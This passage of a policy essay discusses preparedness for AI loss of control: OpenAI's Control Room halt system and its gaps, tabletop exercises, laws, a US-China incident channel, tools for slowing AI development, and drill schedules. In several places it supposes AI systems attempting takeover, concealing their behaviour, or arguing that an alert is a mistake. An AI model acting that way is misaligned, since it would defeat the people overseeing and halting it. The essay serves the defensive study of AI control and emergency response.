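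Officials will be reluctant to cut off the power if they think hospitals will fail and food will run out. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that an emergency shutdown would do less damage. This seems sensible and would help in other disasters too. The suggestion that these preparations might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover is much more speculative.

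Passive loss of control doesn't fit this scheme well. Gruetzemacher counts gradual dependence on AI as accidental, but automatically halting an AI system doesn't help a bank that can't operate without that system. The bank needs staff who can still do the work. It could test this by processing one day's applications without AI every few months, and would probably learn more from that than from any written plan.

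RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across RAND's research on advanced AI, that people have to develop tools and plans long before a crisis. It looks for "no regret" investments, which would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Backup power and trained bank staff are good examples. A plan to shut down a country's networks is less clearly one, since a government could misuse it or trigger it by mistake.

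### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI has built one of the few publicly documented response tools. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks its research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, notes that the company had good reason to change its procedures, because an earlier alert hadn't led to the expected stop.

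凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they either alert someone or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

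The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI hopes to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, every request that depends on it fails until the service is restored. This is a good design for an emergency because an AI couldn't keep running just by disabling Control Room.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring model triggers the halt. If an alert goes unnoticed for 10 minutes and the person on call takes another 20 to decide, the whole response takes 30 minutes and 35 seconds. Halving the halt time would save less than 18 seconds, while pausing the riskiest jobs automatically could save almost half an hour. Automatic pauses will interrupt some harmless jobs, but the company can restart them.

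The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research, but public products rely on separate arrangements. It can't stop a copy of a model on someone else's computers or undo what a model has already done, and it works only if OpenAI is willing to use it. These details fit the view of practitioners surveyed in 2026, who said that restoring control "depends entirely on implementation".

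OpenAI has added checks at other stages of a model's life. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff start using them, and adds protections against misuse before release. The reviews before staff use and before release also keep people in practice when no test result looks alarming.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries, because new abilities emerge with each generation.

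The review stage is also improving. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI is introducing an internal process for staff to report safety problems. A company can learn more from reports of small problems than from waiting for a big one. But the reports would help others more if companies also had to share what they found.

### Laws, exercises and a line to Beijing

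Several official texts now cover loss of control. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess and reduce the risk. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

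*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, added "prevent loss of control" to the principles of its AI safety framework in 2025. Such a principle is useful, as is a duty to report, but neither establishes who would take charge in an emergency.

Governments can act without a plan, but not very predictably. Nolan writes that the Trump administration spent two months in mid-2026 restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems "with few rules or transparency". Two Anthropic models were unavailable for several weeks. Officials who have to improvise may still make the right decision, but companies can't practice following rules that haven't been written.

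Exercises show where improvised responses fail. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. A second round introduced a rival model with similar abilities that anyone could download and run.

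The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They couldn't assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer. Acting against the company was awkward because the government had funded it. No single company could switch off the downloadable model, so the officials lost most of their influence.

These exercises were about misuse by criminals, so they reveal little about how officials would handle an AI that resists them. But a government that can't tell whether it has a crisis or can't get independent information about a model would have the same problems in a loss of control. RAND runs a closer equivalent in the US, called Day After AGI, which simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's most senior members during an AI crisis. Either kind of exercise can reveal gaps, but participants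 who do well in a simulation may still struggle in a real emergency.

Before the September 2026 summit, the US proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel and a regular dialogue, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the channel isn't only for systems that surpass humans.

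Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. That seems right, because an official who gets an alarming message from a stranger in a rival government may well suspect a trick. Monthly test calls would take little effort and would at least show that someone answers.

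Other countries could use existing institutions without needing a new treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to shocks caused by AI. A UN office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents.

### The request to build the means of slowing down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that becomes necessary. It does not call for a pause. The signatories say the world currently lacks these tools, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

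Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. That would require a neutral party that could verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules.

Building these tools early makes a large difference if a warning leaves little time. Suppose it takes two years to develop a way to check how much computing power each company uses for AI research, and another month after that to put a slowdown into effect. A government that starts after the warning needs 25 months. If the danger arrives eight months after the warning, as in the faster case for a trigger set at 4-day projects, the slowdown will take effect 17 months too late. If the government had already built the tools, the slowdown could take effect seven months before the danger arrives.

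This also makes it easier for people who disagree about the risk to support the request. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can still want the option, just as people buy fire extinguishers for houses they don't expect to burn down. But governments could also use the power to slow AI development to protect favoured companies from competitors, or to concentrate control of AI in their own hands. So the rules for using the tools need as much work as the tools themselves.

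The statement sets no deadline and names no agency to do the work, so the work is easy to postpone even if everybody wants it done eventually. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, suggested that companies start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

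### How readiness decays

Readiness can decay without anyone noticing. California spent about $200 million from 2006 on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks for a pandemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain them, which saved less than $6 million a year. When COVID-19 arrived nine years later, California was short of the same equipment. Maintaining them over those nine years would have cost roughly $50 million, about a quarter of the original investment.

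South Korea did better, partly because it had learned from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which killed 38 people there. After that outbreak, the country changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, its disease experts rehearsed for a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia, about a month before the country's first real COVID-19 case. The timing of the exercise was lucky, but the legal change would have been useful whenever an outbreak came.

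Individual skills fade too. Many people who learn to resuscitate someone whose heart has stopped lose much of the skill within months. AI emergency teams are probably too new for anyone to have measured how quickly theirs goes, but a simple model shows why the time between drills matters. If a team loses half its skill every *h* months without practice, and drills every *m* months, its average skill when an emergency strikes at a random time is

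*h*(1 − 2^(−*m*/*h*)) / (*m* ln 2)

This assumes that each drill fully restores the skill. With a half-life of 12 months, the results are:

| Time between drills | Average skill | Skill just before the next drill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | 84% |
| 1 year | 72% | 50% |
| 3 years | 42% | 13% |

A team that drills once a year has lost half its skill just before the next drill, so quarterly drills may well be worth the extra cost. An annual drill might be enough for a skill that fades more slowly, such as knowing whom to call.

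Regular drills can still become a formality. RAND's *Five Key Domains of Incident Management* (2024), based on a five-year project funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns that confusing official doctrine with what people do in an emergency turns incident management into "a box-ticking exercise". An AI company could have an excellent manual and pass every audit even if none of its night staff had ever stopped a real job.

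Rankings can mislead for the same reason. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the US and the UK as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than South Korea, which had ranked ninth. A better test of an AI company would be to start a harmless job that imitates a dangerous one, without telling the staff, and time how long they take to stop it.

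### Whether continuous readiness is worth the cost

Much of the spending would pay for itself by limiting the damage from ordinary incidents. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. The staff who stop a faulty coding agent at 3 a.m. could also be the first to respond to a much more serious incident, using largely the same monitoring, backups and records.

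Frequent small incidents also keep a response team in practice. A company might deal with one every few weeks, but a ministry that handles only national emergencies may go ten years without one. Even if AGI had a constant 12.6 percent chance of arriving each year, the rate that the safety leaders' answers imply for the early 2030s, the chance of waiting more than ten years would be 26 percent. The ministry could keep its team alert in the meantime by having it work on ordinary cyberattacks.

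Small incidents can mislead staff. If a model has stopped every time somebody told it to, staff will expect the next model to stop too, and may not know how to handle an AI that conceals its behaviour or argues convincingly that the alert is a mistake. Exercises can also become outdated, because a scenario written for last year's models may leave out what this year's can do. Outside testers should probably write a new scenario for each major model and keep it secret from the people taking part.

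Staying ready has ongoing costs, but they don't seem prohibitive. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. That is a small expense for a frontier AI company but a bigger burden for a hospital. A poor country may not be able to afford its own AI emergency team, which is a good reason for countries to share one.

Readiness also can't help much if an AI has already become impossible to stop. Suppose half of the expected harm comes from incidents that people could bring under control and half from incidents they couldn't. A response team that halves the harm from the first group reduces the total by only a quarter. Preventing the second group depends on alignment, security and not building certain systems until people know how to control them. These are large projects that a team on permanent standby won't finish.

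Some people expect governments to act only after a disaster. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal found that more than 70 percent of the foreign-policy experts they surveyed saw a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Chatham House (2026) points out that lasting international rules have often followed failures, such as the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the 2007–08 financial crisis.

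Laws and agreements that have no chance of passing today are still worth drafting, because an accident could suddenly make politicians want to act. They would use whatever is ready, and a careful draft would probably be better than one written in the week after the accident. But some accidents may leave nobody able to pass laws, so this can't be the only plan.

### Dates, triggers and upkeep

A deadline suits measures that take a long time to build and stay useful afterwards. A trigger makes more sense for measures that are too expensive or disruptive to keep in force all the time. Abilities that fade need continuous upkeep. Many measures need a combination of these. For example, a halt system should be installed by a deadline, but somebody has to keep testing it after that.

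| Measure | Best handled by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law that lets a government order an AI shutdown | Date | It takes years, and improvising the power in a crisis invites mistakes |
| Tools for checking that companies have slowed down | Date | They have to exist before anyone can agree to use them, and the work is easy to postpone |
| Hiring and training the first inspectors | Date | The lead time is fairly predictable |
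| Halt systems for all frontier research jobs | Date, then upkeep | Installation is a finite project, but new software can break it |
| Most demanding security measures | Trigger, with preparation beforehand | They slow ordinary work, but a warning may not leave time to start from nothing |
| Safety review before staff use or release | Trigger: every new model | The event is easy to observe and doesn't depend on a capability score |
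| New emergency exercise scenarios | Trigger: every major new model | Old scenarios miss new abilities |
| Pausing frontier training | Trigger | It is too costly to do without evidence of danger |
| National emergency meeting on AI | Trigger | Officials otherwise lose time debating whether there is a crisis |
| Monitoring and staff on call | Upkeep | An incident can happen at any hour |
| Test calls between the US and China | Upkeep | Contacts change jobs, and trust takes time to build |
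| Practice at running banks and hospitals without AI | Upkeep | Skills fade gradually, and passive loss of control may give no clear warning |
| Food, medicine and power reserves | Date, then upkeep | They take years to build up, and supplies expire |
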